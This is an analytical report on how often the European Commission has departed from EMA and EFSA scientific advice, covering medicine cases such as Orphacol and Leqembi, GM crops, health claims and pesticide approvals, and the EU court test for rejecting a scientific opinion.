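While the case was pending, the Commission reworded its draft refusal and returned to the standing committee in May 2012. Pharmaceutical Executive's columnist reports that the meeting fell on a public holiday and some members were absent. This time the opponents fell short of the qualified majority then needed to block a draft decision on medicines, so the Commission was free to refuse Orphacol on 25 May. Jansen and colleagues describe a later change that gives a deadlock in the standing committee the same effect as a rejection, so the same vote today would stop the refusal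 at that stage.

CTRS's first lawsuit challenged Dalli's letter, so the formal refusal made it pointless. The company filed a new case six days after the first one closed. On 4 July 2013 the General Court, the EU's second-highest court, annulled the refusal. *The General Court annuls the Commission’s decision refusing to grant a marketing* (General Court of the European Union, 2013) gives the court's reasons, as does *General Court annuls decision of the Commission to refuse marketing authorisation* (Brick Court Chambers, 2013), a summary from the chambers of CTRS's barrister.

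The court held that the French hospital preparations counted as well-established use. The Commission had wrongly excluded them, which made the drug's history of use too short to qualify. The court also held that a company relying on well-established use could invoke exceptional circumstances to explain gaps in its data. CTRS had good reasons for the gaps, because there were very few patients and a controlled trial would have exposed them to serious liver damage or death. The CHMP had itself raised the ethical objection to a trial, and the Commission had not disputed it. The court rejected the argument that approving Orphacol would undermine the protection of innovation and the EU's rules on medicines for children.

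CTRS also complained that the Commission had broken the committee rules. The court had already found for the company on other grounds, so it did not decide this point, leaving open whether the Commission may keep rewording a draft and calling new votes after the governments have rejected it.

The Commission authorised Orphacol in September 2013, almost three years after the first favourable opinion. The delay mattered commercially as well as medically, because an authorised medicine for a rare disease is protected against similar products. According to the *Judgment of the General Court (Seventh Chamber)*, FGK had to ask for an exception to Orphacol's protection when it sought approval for its own cholic acid product.

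The Commission had refused Omnitrop in the same way nine years earlier, although Pharmaceutical Executive's columnist called the later refusal unprecedented. In both cases, the Commission objected mainly to the legal route the company had chosen. It did not find in either case that the scientists had misjudged the drug's benefits and risks.

### Glybera: the scientists change their advice

Glybera was a gene therapy for lipoprotein lipase deficiency, a rare inherited disorder that can cause dangerous attacks of pancreatitis. The CHMP advised against it in June 2011 and again that October, after the company asked for a re-examination. In January 2012, after a discussion with the member states, the Commission asked the CHMP to reconsider the drug only for patients with severe or repeated attacks.

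In April, approval did not win a majority on the CHMP, although the EMA's specialist committee on advanced therapies supported it. In July the CHMP recommended Glybera for the smaller group, and the Commission authorised it in October 2012 as the EU's first gene therapy.

The decision matched the CHMP's final opinion, so there was no formal disagreement, but the Commission's question had turned a refusal into an approval. The Commission had changed the group of patients, so the scientists had to assess a different balance of benefits and risks rather than simply voting again. The drug found few buyers, and its manufacturer let the authorisation expire in 2017.

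### Hydroxyethyl starch: one delay and one extension

Hospitals use hydroxyethyl starch solutions to replace fluid after severe blood loss. Trials linked the solutions to kidney damage and death in critically ill patients, and in 2013 regulators restricted their use. In January 2018 the EMA's drug safety committee found that doctors were still giving them to patients at risk and recommended suspending them throughout the EU.

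National authorities had licensed these products, so the advice went to a coordination group of national regulators rather than to the CHMP. The group supported a suspension by a majority but not unanimously, so the Commission had to decide. It sent the matter back and asked whether a suspension would leave some patients without suitable treatment and whether stricter controls could work instead. The regulators then agreed to keep the products on the market, and the Commission adopted that position in July 2018. Manufacturers could supply them only to hospitals whose staff had been trained.

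The controls did not solve the problem. In February 2022 the safety committee again recommended suspension, and the coordination group again agreed by majority. The Commission confirmed the suspension that May but allowed individual countries to postpone it for up to 18 months where public health required it. This is the only known case in which the Commission accepted the main advice on a medicine but changed its conditions.

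The 2018 decision is also the clearest known example of later evidence counting against a departure from the EMA's advice. Four years of additional controls had not stopped the use that worried the safety committee. The Commission was still reasonable to ask about patients who might lack an alternative, and its 2022 decision allowed countries to answer that question differently.

### Translarna: the same answer, more than a year later

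Translarna treats some boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease that progressively destroys muscle. In 2014 the Commission gave it a conditional authorisation, a licence that regulators grant on incomplete data and review every year while the company carries out further studies. Those studies did not confirm the expected benefit. In September 2023 the CHMP advised against renewing the authorisation, and in January 2024 it confirmed that advice after a re-examination.

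In May 2024 the Commission returned the opinion instead of adopting it and asked the CHMP to consider all the available evidence, including data from patient registries, which follow people receiving ordinary care. The request followed an EU court ruling on the impartiality of the EMA's experts.

The CHMP reached the same conclusion in June and, after another re-examination, in October. The Commission adopted the advice in March 2025 and ended the authorisation, though EU law let countries keep the drug available to existing patients under certain conditions. The drug had stayed on the market for about 14 months after the CHMP's January 2024 opinion. The decision would normally have followed within about two months.

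Concerns about the impartiality of experts also led the Commission to reopen the case of Aplidin, a drug for the blood cancer multiple myeloma. The Commission had refused to authorise the drug in 2018, after two negative opinions from the CHMP. In 2024 the Commission withdrew its refusal, and the EMA agreed to repeat its review from the 2018 re-examination onwards, as Investigate Europe reported. The company, PharmaMar, demanded that the new assessment be impartial and transparent.

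Aplidin is an unusual case because the Commission followed the EMA's advice in its 2018 decision. It belongs in the count of departures because the Commission later withdrew its acceptance of that advice and sent the question back.

### Leqembi: the governments cannot agree

Leqembi (lecanemab) slightly slows the progress of early Alzheimer's disease, but can cause swelling and bleeding in the brain. The CHMP advised against it in July 2024. The company asked for a re-examination, and on 14 November the committee voted by majority to recommend the drug for a narrower group of patients.

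The new opinion excluded people taking anticoagulants and people with two copies of the ApoE4 gene, who face the greatest risk of side effects. It also required regular MRI scans, a controlled access programme and a study of whether these precautions worked, according to *Marketing authorisation for lecanemab for the treatment of early Alzheimer’s disease* (2025), a letter to the health commissioner from Alzheimer Europe, a federation of patient associations.

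The CHMP made this reversal itself, so the Commission did not depart from its advice. The committee also reversed its opinion on Kisunla, a rival drug from Eli Lilly, in 2025. pharmaphorum's *Lilly's appeal unlocks EU approval of Alzheimer's drug* reports that a new dosing schedule with a lower risk of side effects was key to that reversal.

The Commission departed from the EMA's advice on Leqembi in January 2025, when it asked the CHMP whether new safety information required an update to the committee's opinion, according to Alzheimer Europe's *European Medicines Agency reaffirms positive opinion on lecanemab to European Commission* (2025). In February, after reviewing the additional data, the committee reaffirmed its advice by consensus, which it had not reached in November.

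On 21 March the governments' representatives on the standing committee failed to reach a qualified majority either way, and on 7 April the appeal committee also delivered no opinion, according to Alzheimer Europe's *After Appeal Committee “no opinion” on lecanemab for the treatment of Alzheimer’s* (2025). The Commission could now decide alone. Alzheimer Europe had urged it to approve lecanemab in that event, warning against overturning a scientific evaluation for "potentially more political and socio-economic reasons".

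The Commission authorised Leqembi on 15 April 2025, five months after the favourable opinion. The medicine was still authorised in February 2026, when the CHMP gave its grounds for changing the terms of the authorisation after a routine review of safety data (European Medicines Agency, *Scientific conclusions and grounds for the variation to the terms*, 2026).

The deadlocked votes are not themselves departures from the EMA's advice, because the Commission was proposing to follow it. They do show that governments can disagree over a medicine, as they can over genetically modified food.

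### The known cases by type

| Case | EMA's advice | What the Commission did | Type of divergence | Who prevailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omnitrop, 2003 | Authorise | Refused | Reversed result | The Commission; a new application succeeded in 2006 |
| Orphacol, 2010–2013 | Authorise | Sent the opinion back, then refused | Opinion sent back; reversed result | The EMA, after a court ruling |
| Glybera, 2012 | Refuse | Asked about a smaller group of patients | Opinion sent back | The Commission; the CHMP changed its advice |
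| Hydroxyethyl starch, 2018 | Suspend | Asked about patient needs and stricter controls | Opinion sent back | The Commission; the products stayed on sale |
| Hydroxyethyl starch, 2022 | Suspend | Suspended, with optional national delays | Changed conditions | Mostly the EMA |
| Aplidin, 2024 | Refuse | Dropped its own 2018 refusal | Opinion sent back | Neither at that point; the company obtained a new review |
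| Translarna, 2024–2025 | Do not renew | Asked for a new look at the evidence | Opinion sent back | The EMA |
| Leqembi, 2025 | Authorise for a narrower group | Asked about new safety information | Opinion sent back | The EMA |

No known case was left permanently undecided because the Commission failed to act. Orphacol came closest, in the months between the appeal committee's vote and the formal refusal.

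The number of opinions provides a rough sense of scale, although the available totals cover different groups of medicines and leave some years out.

| Period | Opinions on new applications | Known cases arising from them |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–2002 | 242 published opinions | None |
| 2010–2014 | 380 (358 positive, 22 negative) | Orphacol, Glybera |
| 2016–2020 | 400 | Aplidin |

The European Medicines Agency's figures for 2010–2014 are the best basis for estimating a rate. Two known departures among 380 opinions is about 0.5%, and one refusal against the advice is about 0.3%. More than a third of the positive opinions concerned generics and similar applications, which rarely cause controversy, but the rate is still below 1% without them. Omnitrop falls in a gap between the periods, Leqembi came after them, and the Translarna opinions concerned a renewal, not a new application.

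Negative advice makes up a larger share of the disputes than of all opinions. About 6% of the opinions in 2010–2014 were negative, but for three of the six medicines whose cases went through the CHMP or its predecessor, the dispute began with a refusal or a recommendation not to renew. Six medicines are too few for a firm conclusion, but the pattern is plausible because a company that receives a negative opinion from the EMA has a strong reason to press the Commission for another review.

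The number of negative opinions also understates how often companies failed to convince the scientists. *Clinical evidence deficiencies drive CHMP negative opinions and pre-opinion withdrawals* (Pennings, Boruah and Zwiers, 2026) covers full applications for new medicines from 2021 to 2025. Of these, 16 received a negative opinion, and companies withdrew another 31 after an unfavourable assessment, so the Commission never received an opinion on those 31 that it could reject.

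A long delay between the EMA's opinion and the Commission's decision is a reason to check the file for an unreported departure, but it is not evidence of a disagreement. Jansen and colleagues found that decisions on new cancer drugs between 2016 and 2020 took a median of 60 days after the opinion, but one took 198. They suggest several possible causes of delay, including legal checks, safety concerns, intellectual property disputes and staff shortages.

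The records needed for a more complete count exist. The European Medicines Agency lists the CHMP's opinions in the annexes to its annual reports, and the Commission publishes its decisions in a register. Matching the two would reveal any further refusals like Omnitrop's. Finding changed conditions would take more work, because someone would have to compare the prescribing information attached to each opinion with the version in the decision.

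## How often has the Commission departed from EFSA's advice on food?

The Commission has followed EFSA's advice much more closely for some products than for others. It has authorised genetically modified (GM) food and feed in line with that advice even when governments could not agree, but it has never decided whether farmers may grow a GM maize that EFSA first assessed favourably in 2005. It has refused a few health claims that EFSA supported and put about 2,000 other claims on hold. It has also approved pesticides about which EFSA had recorded serious concerns, though there is no independent count of those approvals.

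In its 2018 review of food law, the European Commission said that decision-makers had not followed EFSA's opinion "in a very few cases" and had justified each departure in the text of the decision. It gave examples but no total.

### Why a single rate would mislead

For health claims, the rate of departure depends on whether claims put on hold are counted. When the EU began drawing up a list of permitted claims, national governments forwarded about 44,000 suggestions, which the Commission merged into 4,637. Sponsors withdrew 331, and the Commission put 1,548 claims about plants on hold, which left EFSA with 2,758 to assess by mid-2011. Only a handful of known refusals went against a favourable opinion, far less than 1% of the claims assessed. But the Commission also put on hold 530 plant claims that EFSA had already assessed. If these undecided claims count as departures, the rate rises to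 about 19%.

An average across all food products would be even harder to interpret. It would mostly reflect the thousands of health claims rather than the few dozen opinions on GM products, although a misleading yoghurt label matters much less than a pesticide in drinking water. A combined rate would also not show who departed from the advice. For example, the Commission wanted to follow EFSA on chemical rinses for poultry, but national governments stopped it.

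### GM food and feed: deadlocked votes, authorised products

For most GM foods, EFSA gives a favourable opinion, the governments deadlock in both committees, and the Commission authorises the product alone. In an April 2015 review, the Commission found that governments had never reached a qualified majority in favour of a GM food or feed since the current law took effect in 2004. Lawmakers had meant the Commission to decide alone only in exceptional cases, but it was doing so routinely for these products.

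On 24 April 2015 the Commission cleared a backlog by authorising ten GM products for food and feed, adding to the 58 already authorised in the EU, and renewing seven older authorisations. EFSA had given a favourable opinion on all 17, and national governments had deadlocked twice on each. The Commission is not known to have refused any GM food or feed that EFSA had found safe. A comparable count is missing for the years since 2015, but the votes have generally continued to end in deadlock.

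The Commission was slow to reach these decisions. In January 2016 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, criticised it for taking too long over applications for GM food and feed. A company loses sales while its product waits years for a decision, even if the Commission eventually follows EFSA's advice.

The European Parliament has also objected to these authorisations. During its 2014–2019 term it adopted 36 resolutions against GM products, 33 of them on food and feed and three on cultivation. Members worried about weedkiller residues on crops engineered to survive spraying, and complained that the Commission was acting without the support of a majority of governments. Such resolutions do not bind the Commission, which went on authorising GM food and feed.

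The Commission has therefore followed EFSA on GM food about as closely as it has followed the EMA on medicines. Governments back almost every draft on medicines but give far less support to those on GM food. The Commission could not have followed EFSA so closely if it had needed as much support for GM food as it gets for medicines.

### Maize 1507: five years in court and no decision

A company needs separate permission to have a GM crop grown in the EU, and the Commission has handled these applications quite differently. Maize 1507, from the American seed company Pioneer, produces a protein that kills the European corn borer, a moth whose larvae tunnel into the stalks. It also tolerates the weedkiller glufosinate. The EU has allowed imports of the maize for feed since 2005 and for food since 2006. Pioneer applied in 2001 for permission to have it grown in the EU.

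EFSA gave a favourable opinion on cultivation in January 2005 and confirmed it several times in later years, when the Commission asked it to consider new studies. Pioneer sued the Commission in 2007 for failing to act. In February 2009 the Commission put a draft authorisation to the governments' committee, which deadlocked. The rules at the time required the Commission to send a proposal to the ministers in the Council without delay. It did not, and Pioneer sued again in 2010.

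On 26 September 2013 the General Court ruled that the Commission had unlawfully failed to act. The Commission sent its proposal to the Council that November. When ministers discussed it in February 2014, 19 of the 28 governments opposed the maize, five supported it and four abstained. Council votes were weighted by country at the time, and the 19 opponents fell short of the majority needed to reject the proposal. The decision therefore returned to the Commission, which did not take it.

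In 2015 the EU changed the law so that countries could ban the cultivation of a GM crop without disputing its safety. More than half of them did so. This might have made it easier for the Commission to authorise maize 1507 for cultivation in the rest, and in 2017 it put a new draft to the governments. Both committees deadlocked. The Commission had authorised dozens of GM foods after the same kind of deadlock, but it did not authorise the maize for cultivation.

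Pioneer's victory in court was of limited use because the judges could only rule on the step the Commission had skipped. The Commission complied by sending the proposal to the Council, then stopped again at the next step. The company would have had to bring another case to challenge that, with no guarantee of a decision before the product was obsolete.

The Commission took the opposite approach to another GM crop, the Amflora potato, and this also caused it problems. The German company BASF had designed the potato to produce starch for industry. EFSA found it safe in 2005, but the Commission asked for a further opinion because the plant contained an antibiotic-resistance gene. EFSA again reached a favourable conclusion in 2009, though two of its experts dissented. The Commission authorised the potato in March 2010 without submitting its revised drafts to the governments' committees. Hungary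 sued, and the General Court annulled the authorisation for that reason in December 2013. By then BASF had stopped selling the potato in Europe.

### Health claims: true but unhelpful

EFSA found enough evidence for only about one in five of the general health claims it had assessed by 2011. The Commission merged many of the supported claims and put 222 on the first list of permitted claims in 2012. Companies had to remove most of the rejected claims from their packaging. Disputes between the Commission and EFSA have mostly been about claims that EFSA accepted.

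The European Commission gives three examples in its 2018 review. EFSA agreed that fats help the body absorb certain vitamins, that sodium helps to maintain normal muscle function and that the body uses glucose to produce energy. But the Commission kept all three claims off the list because they conflicted with generally accepted nutrition and health principles. Health authorities advise most people to eat less salt and sugar, so a label praising either could encourage them to eat more.

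Dextro Energy, a German company that sells cubes of almost pure glucose, applied in 2011 to use five claims about glucose, including that it supports normal physical activity and contributes to normal muscle function. EFSA found that the evidence established the link between glucose and energy metabolism. In January 2015 the Commission refused all five claims. Dextro Energy challenged the refusal in court, arguing that the Commission had no good reason to reject statements that EFSA had found to be true.

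The General Court dismissed the case on 16 March 2016. It held that EFSA's task was to check whether the evidence supported a claim, while the Commission also had to consider whether allowing it would be consistent with accepted health advice. Since the average consumer should eat less sugar, the Commission could refuse claims that would encourage people to eat more. The court also held that a factually correct label could still mislead consumers if it mentioned only the benefits of glucose and left out the risks of too much sugar.

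Dextro Energy had suggested aiming the claims at people who exercise, or adding conditions of use. The court did not accept that this would solve the problem, because the Commission was entitled to consider the effect on the whole population. It also rejected the company's arguments that the refusal was disproportionate and treated it less favourably than other firms. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, upheld the judgment on 8 June 2017.

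The Commission based its refusal on the wider factors that it may consider under food law but not under medicines law, so this kind of divergence does not imply that it doubted the science.

Parliament has also prevented the Commission from following EFSA's advice on health claims about caffeine. EFSA had accepted evidence that caffeine increases alertness and improves concentration, and the Commission drafted a regulation to permit such claims. In July 2016 Parliament vetoed the draft, mainly because companies could have used the claims to sell sugary energy drinks to teenagers.

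### The plant claims that nobody decides

In 2010, the Commission paused work on botanical claims, which concern plants and plant extracts. EFSA had assessed 530 of them and judged almost all to be unproven, usually because companies had no studies in people. Many producers considered this unfair because, under EU medicines law, a company can register a traditional herbal remedy based on its long use. A herbal tea might therefore carry a statement about digestion if it was sold as a medicine but not if it was sold as a food.

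The Commission wanted time to consider whether to accept evidence from traditional use for foods too, but it did not settle the question. EFSA has given opinions on 530 of the 2,078 claims and none on the other 1,548, so only the 530 can count as divergence from its advice.

When the Commission leaves a decision open, the effect depends on what the law allows in the meantime. Pioneer may not sell maize 1507 to European farmers until the Commission authorises it, so the delay works like a refusal. Transitional rules have let companies keep using many botanical claims, even where EFSA found the evidence inadequate. For these companies the delay works more like permission, and those with an unfavourable opinion from EFSA may be content for the Commission never to decide.

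In April 2025 the Court of Justice ruled in *Novel Nutriology* that companies may not advertise botanical products with health claims the Commission has yet to examine, unless the transitional rules cover those claims. The case concerned a German food supplement containing saffron and melon extracts. By then the Commission's pause in examining botanical claims had lasted more than 14 years.

### What EFSA reports about a pesticide

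EFSA's advice on pesticides is harder to compare with the Commission's decisions than its advice on health claims, because it does not end with a simple yes or no. The company chooses one or more representative uses, such as spraying a weedkiller on vines in spring. EFSA and national experts assess those uses and list the problems they find. The Commission can approve the active substance if at least one use is safe in at least one member state, and leave the rest to national licensing.

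The most serious problem that EFSA can report is a "critical area of concern". EFSA defined the term during a European Ombudsman inquiry that ended in November 2020 with the *Decision in joint cases 1570/2018/JF-JN and 1973/2018/JF-JN*. EFSA uses it when it has enough information to assess a substance's representative uses, expects harm to health or groundwater or unacceptable damage to the environment, and finds the same concern in every use. It does not expect such a substance to meet the legal criteria for approval.

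EFSA, by contrast, reports a data gap when it cannot finish part of the assessment because the company has supplied too little information. The substance may turn out to be harmless. The Commission has approved substances with either kind of problem, and campaigners have objected to both practices.

### The first inquiry: ten pesticides

In 2013, Pesticide Action Network Europe (PAN Europe), an umbrella group of campaign organisations, complained to the European Ombudsman about ten active substances, which it had selected from 88 that companies had submitted under a special resubmission procedure. The Ombudsman closed the inquiry in February 2016 with the *Decision in case 12/2013/MDC on the practices of the European Commission*. The Commission admitted that it had approved all ten substances before experts could complete relevant parts of the assessment, for which the companies had not provided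 enough information. EFSA had raised concerns about each substance.

The Commission had dealt with the gaps by approving the substances and asking the companies for "confirmatory data" afterwards. One example is the fungicide bromuconazole. According to the European Ombudsman's 2015 proposal for settling the case, EFSA had named two critical areas of concern: a potential risk to consumers from substances that form as bromuconazole breaks down, and a high long-term risk to plant-eating mammals. The Commission addressed both by requesting more data. It also required protective equipment for workers and untreated strips of land to limit the spread of the chemical, as EFSA had proposed.

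In its defence, the Commission argued that it may sometimes legitimately depart from EFSA's conclusions, since it has to decide how much remaining risk is acceptable. It said that a data gap might reflect only a disagreement among experts, or a local question that national authorities could settle. It also said that EFSA sometimes identified a risk using very cautious theoretical models, and that field measurements might show a smaller risk.

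These points are reasonable for some data gaps but much weaker for a critical area of concern. The European Ombudsman found it difficult to understand how the Commission could conclude that substances with such a concern would have no harmful effects, and considered that the Commission "may be too lenient". She also doubted that some of the Commission's safeguards had legal force. The Commission often told member states to "pay particular attention" to a risk, or to reduce it "where appropriate", without specifying what they had to do.

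In June 2020 the European Ombudsman reported that the data that arrived later had revealed problems with two of the ten substances. The Commission limited how much of the weedkiller haloxyfop-P farmers could apply, and how often, to protect groundwater. For the insecticide malathion, the new data did not show that the risk to birds was acceptable, and the Commission proposed restricting its use to greenhouses. Two out of ten is a high proportion for data that were supposed only to confirm a product's safety, but the ten substances are too small and selective a sample to generalise to all pesticides.

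### Approving first and asking for data later

The current pesticides law allows requests for confirmatory data in limited circumstances, for instance when new scientific requirements emerge during an assessment. The Commission largely accepted the Ombudsman's proposals to use these requests sparingly, and reported on its progress in February 2018. According to its *Commission Report in reply to a further remark from the European Ombudsman*, 24 of the 65 approvals and renewals under the current law (37%) included such a request.

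The 24 requests varied in importance. Eight concerned the exact composition of the substance, sometimes because the company had tested a batch from a pilot plant and would later make the pesticide in a full-size factory. Ten concerned what happens to residues when waterworks treat drinking water. Others asked whether a breakdown product could damage DNA or whether the substance could disrupt hormones. Some requests covered more than one question. Not all the requests count as departures from EFSA's advice, because a routine check on a factory's output does not contradict an opinion.

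PAN Europe found no decline in the practice. PAN Europe's *Comment to the Ombudsman* (2020) gives these annual shares, which the group calculated from a table that the Commission had supplied:

| Year | Approval decisions with a request for confirmatory data |
|---|---|
| 2015 | 37% |
| 2016 | 60% |
| 2017 | 38% |
| 2018 | 50% |
| 2019 | 55% |

PAN Europe is a campaign group and was the complainant in both inquiries, but the underlying figures came from the Commission. The shares fluctuate too much to establish a steady rise, but they contradict the Ombudsman's expectation in 2016 that use of the procedure would fall significantly within a few years.

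The questions about drinking water show why the practice persisted. The EU restricted the fungicide tolylfluanid in 2007 after evidence emerged that water treatment could turn its residues into NDMA, a harmful compound, and withdrew its approval in 2010. In 112 later assessments, EFSA therefore looked for evidence on whether water treatment could make pesticide residues more dangerous. It was not satisfied in 80 of them, according to the Commission's *Comments of the Commission on the preliminary findings of the European Ombudsman*, sent in 2020.

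The Commission took the 80 failures as proof that companies needed official guidance on which studies to carry out. In October 2019 it asked EFSA and the EU's chemicals agency to write that guidance within two years. EFSA argued that companies could already use published research. Guidance would clearly have helped, but the other 32 assessments partly support EFSA, since they show that companies could succeed without it. In 20 of them the original file dealt with the issue adequately, and in the other 12 the company satisfied EFSA when asked for more information.

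### The second inquiry: five pesticides

In 2018 PAN Europe complained again, about approvals the Commission had granted despite critical areas of concern. The Ombudsman inspected the Commission's files on five substances. EFSA had reported that it could not identify a safe use for flazasulfuron, isofetamid or epoxiconazole. It had also named critical areas of concern for epoxiconazole, picolinafen and benzovindiflupyr. The Ombudsman chose the five from a list PAN Europe supplied, so they show that such approvals happened, but not how often.

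The European Commission replied that it refuses a substance if EFSA's conclusions identify no safe use in any member state. It blamed the apparent contradictions partly on the way EFSA had summarised its findings. For example, experts use eight models of soil and climate in different parts of Europe to estimate whether a pesticide will reach groundwater. EFSA recorded a critical area of concern if the pesticide exceeded the legal limit of 0.1 micrograms per litre in more than half of the models, even if it met the limit in the others.

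If a weedkiller failed in the five models that represent wet regions and passed in the three that represent dry ones, EFSA would report a critical concern. The Commission could still approve the weedkiller and leave licensing to the authorities in dry countries. On this account, EFSA and the Commission would agree about the groundwater and disagree only about how to summarise the results for the whole EU.

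The weedkiller flazasulfuron fits this explanation fairly well. One of its breakdown products stayed below the relevant limit in three of seven models. Another stayed below its limit when farmers treated citrus fruit or grapes, or treated olives in March, but not when they treated olives between October and December. The Commission left the autumn treatment of olives off its list of supported uses. It also refused to renew the approval of two other pesticides, isoproturon and chlorothalonil, for which the models predicted groundwater contamination above the limit in every case.

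The Commission's explanation does not answer all of the European Ombudsman's criticism. EFSA confirmed that the Commission had not asked it to clarify its findings on flazasulfuron, isofetamid or epoxiconazole. The Commission considered the findings clear enough and also relied on reports from national experts and comments from governments and companies. The Ombudsman concluded that EFSA, lacking the data, had not assessed the uses that the Commission approved. If the safe uses were as clear as the Commission maintained, EFSA could have confirmed them quickly.

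The inquiry also casts doubt on the Commission's 2018 statement that it always justified its departures. The European Ombudsman found that the reports on these substances did not clearly explain why the Commission had approved them despite EFSA's conclusions. The Commission conceded that non-experts might struggle with two of the reports, and that it had been less open about its reasons in 2008, when it approved epoxiconazole, than it later became.

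The Ombudsman closed the inquiry with three non-binding suggestions. The Commission should approve substances only for uses that EFSA has reviewed and confirmed to be safe, and should consult the agency about any others. It should publish a plain-language explanation of each approval. It should be especially careful about requesting data that a company may not be able to provide for years. By then EFSA had begun to describe possible safe uses in more detail, and the Commission was asking it to clarify ambiguous conclusions.

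The number of approvals that went against a critical area of concern is unknown. PAN Europe alleges hundreds, including at least 80 where EFSA had found a high risk to birds and 70 where it had found a high risk to mammals. The group did not publish a list with its letter, and the same substance may appear under several headings. The Ombudsman's five cases are the best documented, but the true number could be much larger. To find it, someone would have to compare EFSA's conclusion on every substance with the Commission's report.

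The renewal of the weedkiller glyphosate does not count as a departure, because the Commission's decision was in line with EFSA's main conclusion. EFSA reported in July 2023 that it had found no critical areas of concern, although it noted some data gaps. Governments could not agree among themselves on a ten-year renewal in October, or on appeal in November, and the Commission then renewed the approval itself.

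### Titanium dioxide, baby bottles and poultry rinses

There is no overall count for food additives either, but in one prominent case the Commission followed EFSA's advice at some cost to industry. Manufacturers had long used titanium dioxide to whiten sweets, chewing gum and icing. EFSA found no cause for concern in 2016. In May 2021, after reviewing newer studies, it concluded that it could no longer consider the additive safe because it could not rule out damage to DNA. The governments supported a ban, and the Commission adopted it in January 2022. Companies had until August to stop using the additive in food.

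The EU continued to allow titanium dioxide in medicines, where it coats and colours many tablets. The EMA had warned that replacing it could cause shortages. The Commission followed the advice of both agencies, and its decisions on the substance differed because each agency had assessed a different use.

The Commission was stricter than EFSA about bisphenol A, a chemical in some hard plastics. In 2010 EFSA saw no reason to lower its estimate of the safe intake, but in 2011 the Commission banned the chemical from plastic baby bottles under the precautionary principle. The Commission says it has used the principle for provisional measures only a few times. Later science supported the ban, and in 2023 EFSA cut that estimate by a factor of 20,000. In 2024 the Commission extended the ban to most other materials that touch food.

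EU governments rejected EFSA's advice in 2008. American producers often rinse poultry carcasses with chemicals such as chlorine dioxide to kill bacteria, and the United States wanted the EU to accept the treated meat. EFSA had concluded in 2005 that four such chemicals raised no safety concern under the proposed conditions of use, and the Commission drafted a measure to permit them. On 2 June 2008, 26 of the 27 governments voted against it and the United Kingdom abstained. Ministers rejected it by the same margin that December.

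The governments objected partly because producers might use a final chemical wash to make up for poor hygiene on the farm or in the slaughterhouse. They also worried about the effects on the environment and on bacterial resistance. EFSA's finding about the safety of the meat did not settle these concerns. The governments did not oppose every such treatment, and in 2013 the EU allowed slaughterhouses to use lactic acid on beef carcasses after a favourable opinion from EFSA.

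Many other food products attract little public attention but can still wait a long time for a decision. The European Commission found that the committee stage took an average of 434 days for novel foods, which are foods with no significant history of consumption in the EU. It attributed such delays largely to discussions with governments about what conditions to set.

### The record by product type

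The table groups the known cases by product and by kind of divergence. The counts are minimums, and most cannot be converted into rates because there is no reliable total to divide them by.

| Product | Reversed result | Changed conditions | Opinion sent back | Decision never taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM food and feed | None known; 17 of 17 decisions in April 2015 followed EFSA | No count | No count | None known, but long delays |
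| GM crops for cultivation | None known | None known | Maize 1507 and the Amflora potato | Maize 1507 |
| Health claims | Claims about fats, sodium and glucose; Parliament blocked claims about caffeine | No count | No count | 530 botanical claims with an EFSA opinion, plus 1,548 without one |
| Pesticides | Five approvals in the 2020 inquiry, though the Commission disputes that they contradicted EFSA | 24 of 65 approvals required data later; not all were departures | No count | No count |
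| Food additives | No count; the Commission followed EFSA on titanium dioxide | No count | No count | No count |
| Plastic baby bottles | The Commission banned bisphenol A | None known | None known | None known |
| Poultry rinses | The governments rejected the Commission's draft | None known | None known | None known |

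## When may the Commission reject a scientific opinion?

The Commission may reject a scientific opinion if it explains why and its reasons are scientifically at least as sound as those in the opinion. An EU court set this test in 2002, in a case about antibiotics in animal feed. Judges have also annulled Commission decisions that followed the scientific advice, because the Commission had exceeded its powers, misapplied the law or relied on experts with a conflict of interest.

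### Pfizer: a ban that the scientists did not support

Farmers used to add antibiotics to animal feed to make the animals grow faster. One was virginiamycin, which only Pfizer produced. It belongs to the streptogramins, a class of drugs that doctors also use against human infections. Denmark banned virginiamycin in feed because it feared that bacteria in livestock would become resistant to the whole class and that the resistance would spread to people. The Danish laboratory that warned of this risk conceded that there was no acute threat, since doctors in Denmark were not yet using streptogramins.

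According to Segnana's *The Precautionary Principle* (2002), the Commission then consulted the Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition (SCAN), one of its advisory committees before EFSA existed. On 10 July 1998 SCAN concluded that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark and that the Danish data did not justify a ban. It wanted figures on how much resistance passed from livestock to people. A week later Denmark produced a study on live rats with new evidence of such transfer, but SCAN replied only that the study added nothing new.

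In December 1998 the Council nevertheless banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics from feed, as the Commission had proposed. Pfizer sued the Council in the Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, and asked it to suspend the ban while the case was pending. The court's president refused in June 1999, ruling that economic interests could not outweigh public health, according to the Court of Justice's *The President of the Court of First Instance rules that economic interests* (1999). The court upheld the ban on 11 September 2002.

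Pfizer argued that the Council could not reach a conclusion that its own scientific committee, SCAN, had rejected. The court replied that SCAN's job was to analyse the facts so that the institutions could make an informed decision. It added that SCAN's members had no democratic mandate or political responsibility, and that "scientific legitimacy is not a sufficient basis for the exercise of public authority".

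The court still required an institution that departs from an opinion such as SCAN's to compare its own findings with those of the scientists and explain why it disagrees. Its reasons must be "of a scientific level at least commensurate with that of the opinion". The medicines and food laws also require reasons, but do not set a scientific standard for them.

The Council met the standard partly by using SCAN's own work. As Segnana notes, the court found that the Council had relied mainly on matters that SCAN had analysed, and cited three studies supporting a link between antibiotics in feed and resistance in humans. The Council and SCAN disagreed less about the facts than about whether the evidence was strong enough to act on. The standard would be much harder to meet if the Commission claimed that its scientists had misread a clinical trial.

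### Where the Commission can find its reasons

The Commission has no laboratories or scientific panels comparable to the agencies'. Later in 2002 the same court said that the Commission could not itself assess a medicine's efficacy or harmfulness. In practice, it needs other scientists to provide reasons for disagreeing with an opinion.

The court limited the choice of scientists by requiring advice on consumer health to meet standards of excellence, independence and transparency. The standing committee of national representatives had discussed the rat study, but this did not count as scientific advice because the committee was not independent and did not publish its analysis. SCAN's brief reply did not count either, because SCAN had not followed its own procedure or given reasons.

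An institution may act on complex new evidence without a proper opinion only in exceptional circumstances. The court found such circumstances in Pfizer's case because SCAN's earlier opinion, the Danish data and the company's comments had already given the institutions enough information to judge the rat study.

The court was more lenient in a parallel case about bacitracin zinc, another of the banned antibiotics. SCAN had given no opinion on it, but the court upheld the ban, accepting SCAN's opinions on the other antibiotics together with reports from the World Health Organization and national bodies. This weakens the test somewhat, although the institutions still had to show that they had relied on reputable scientific work.

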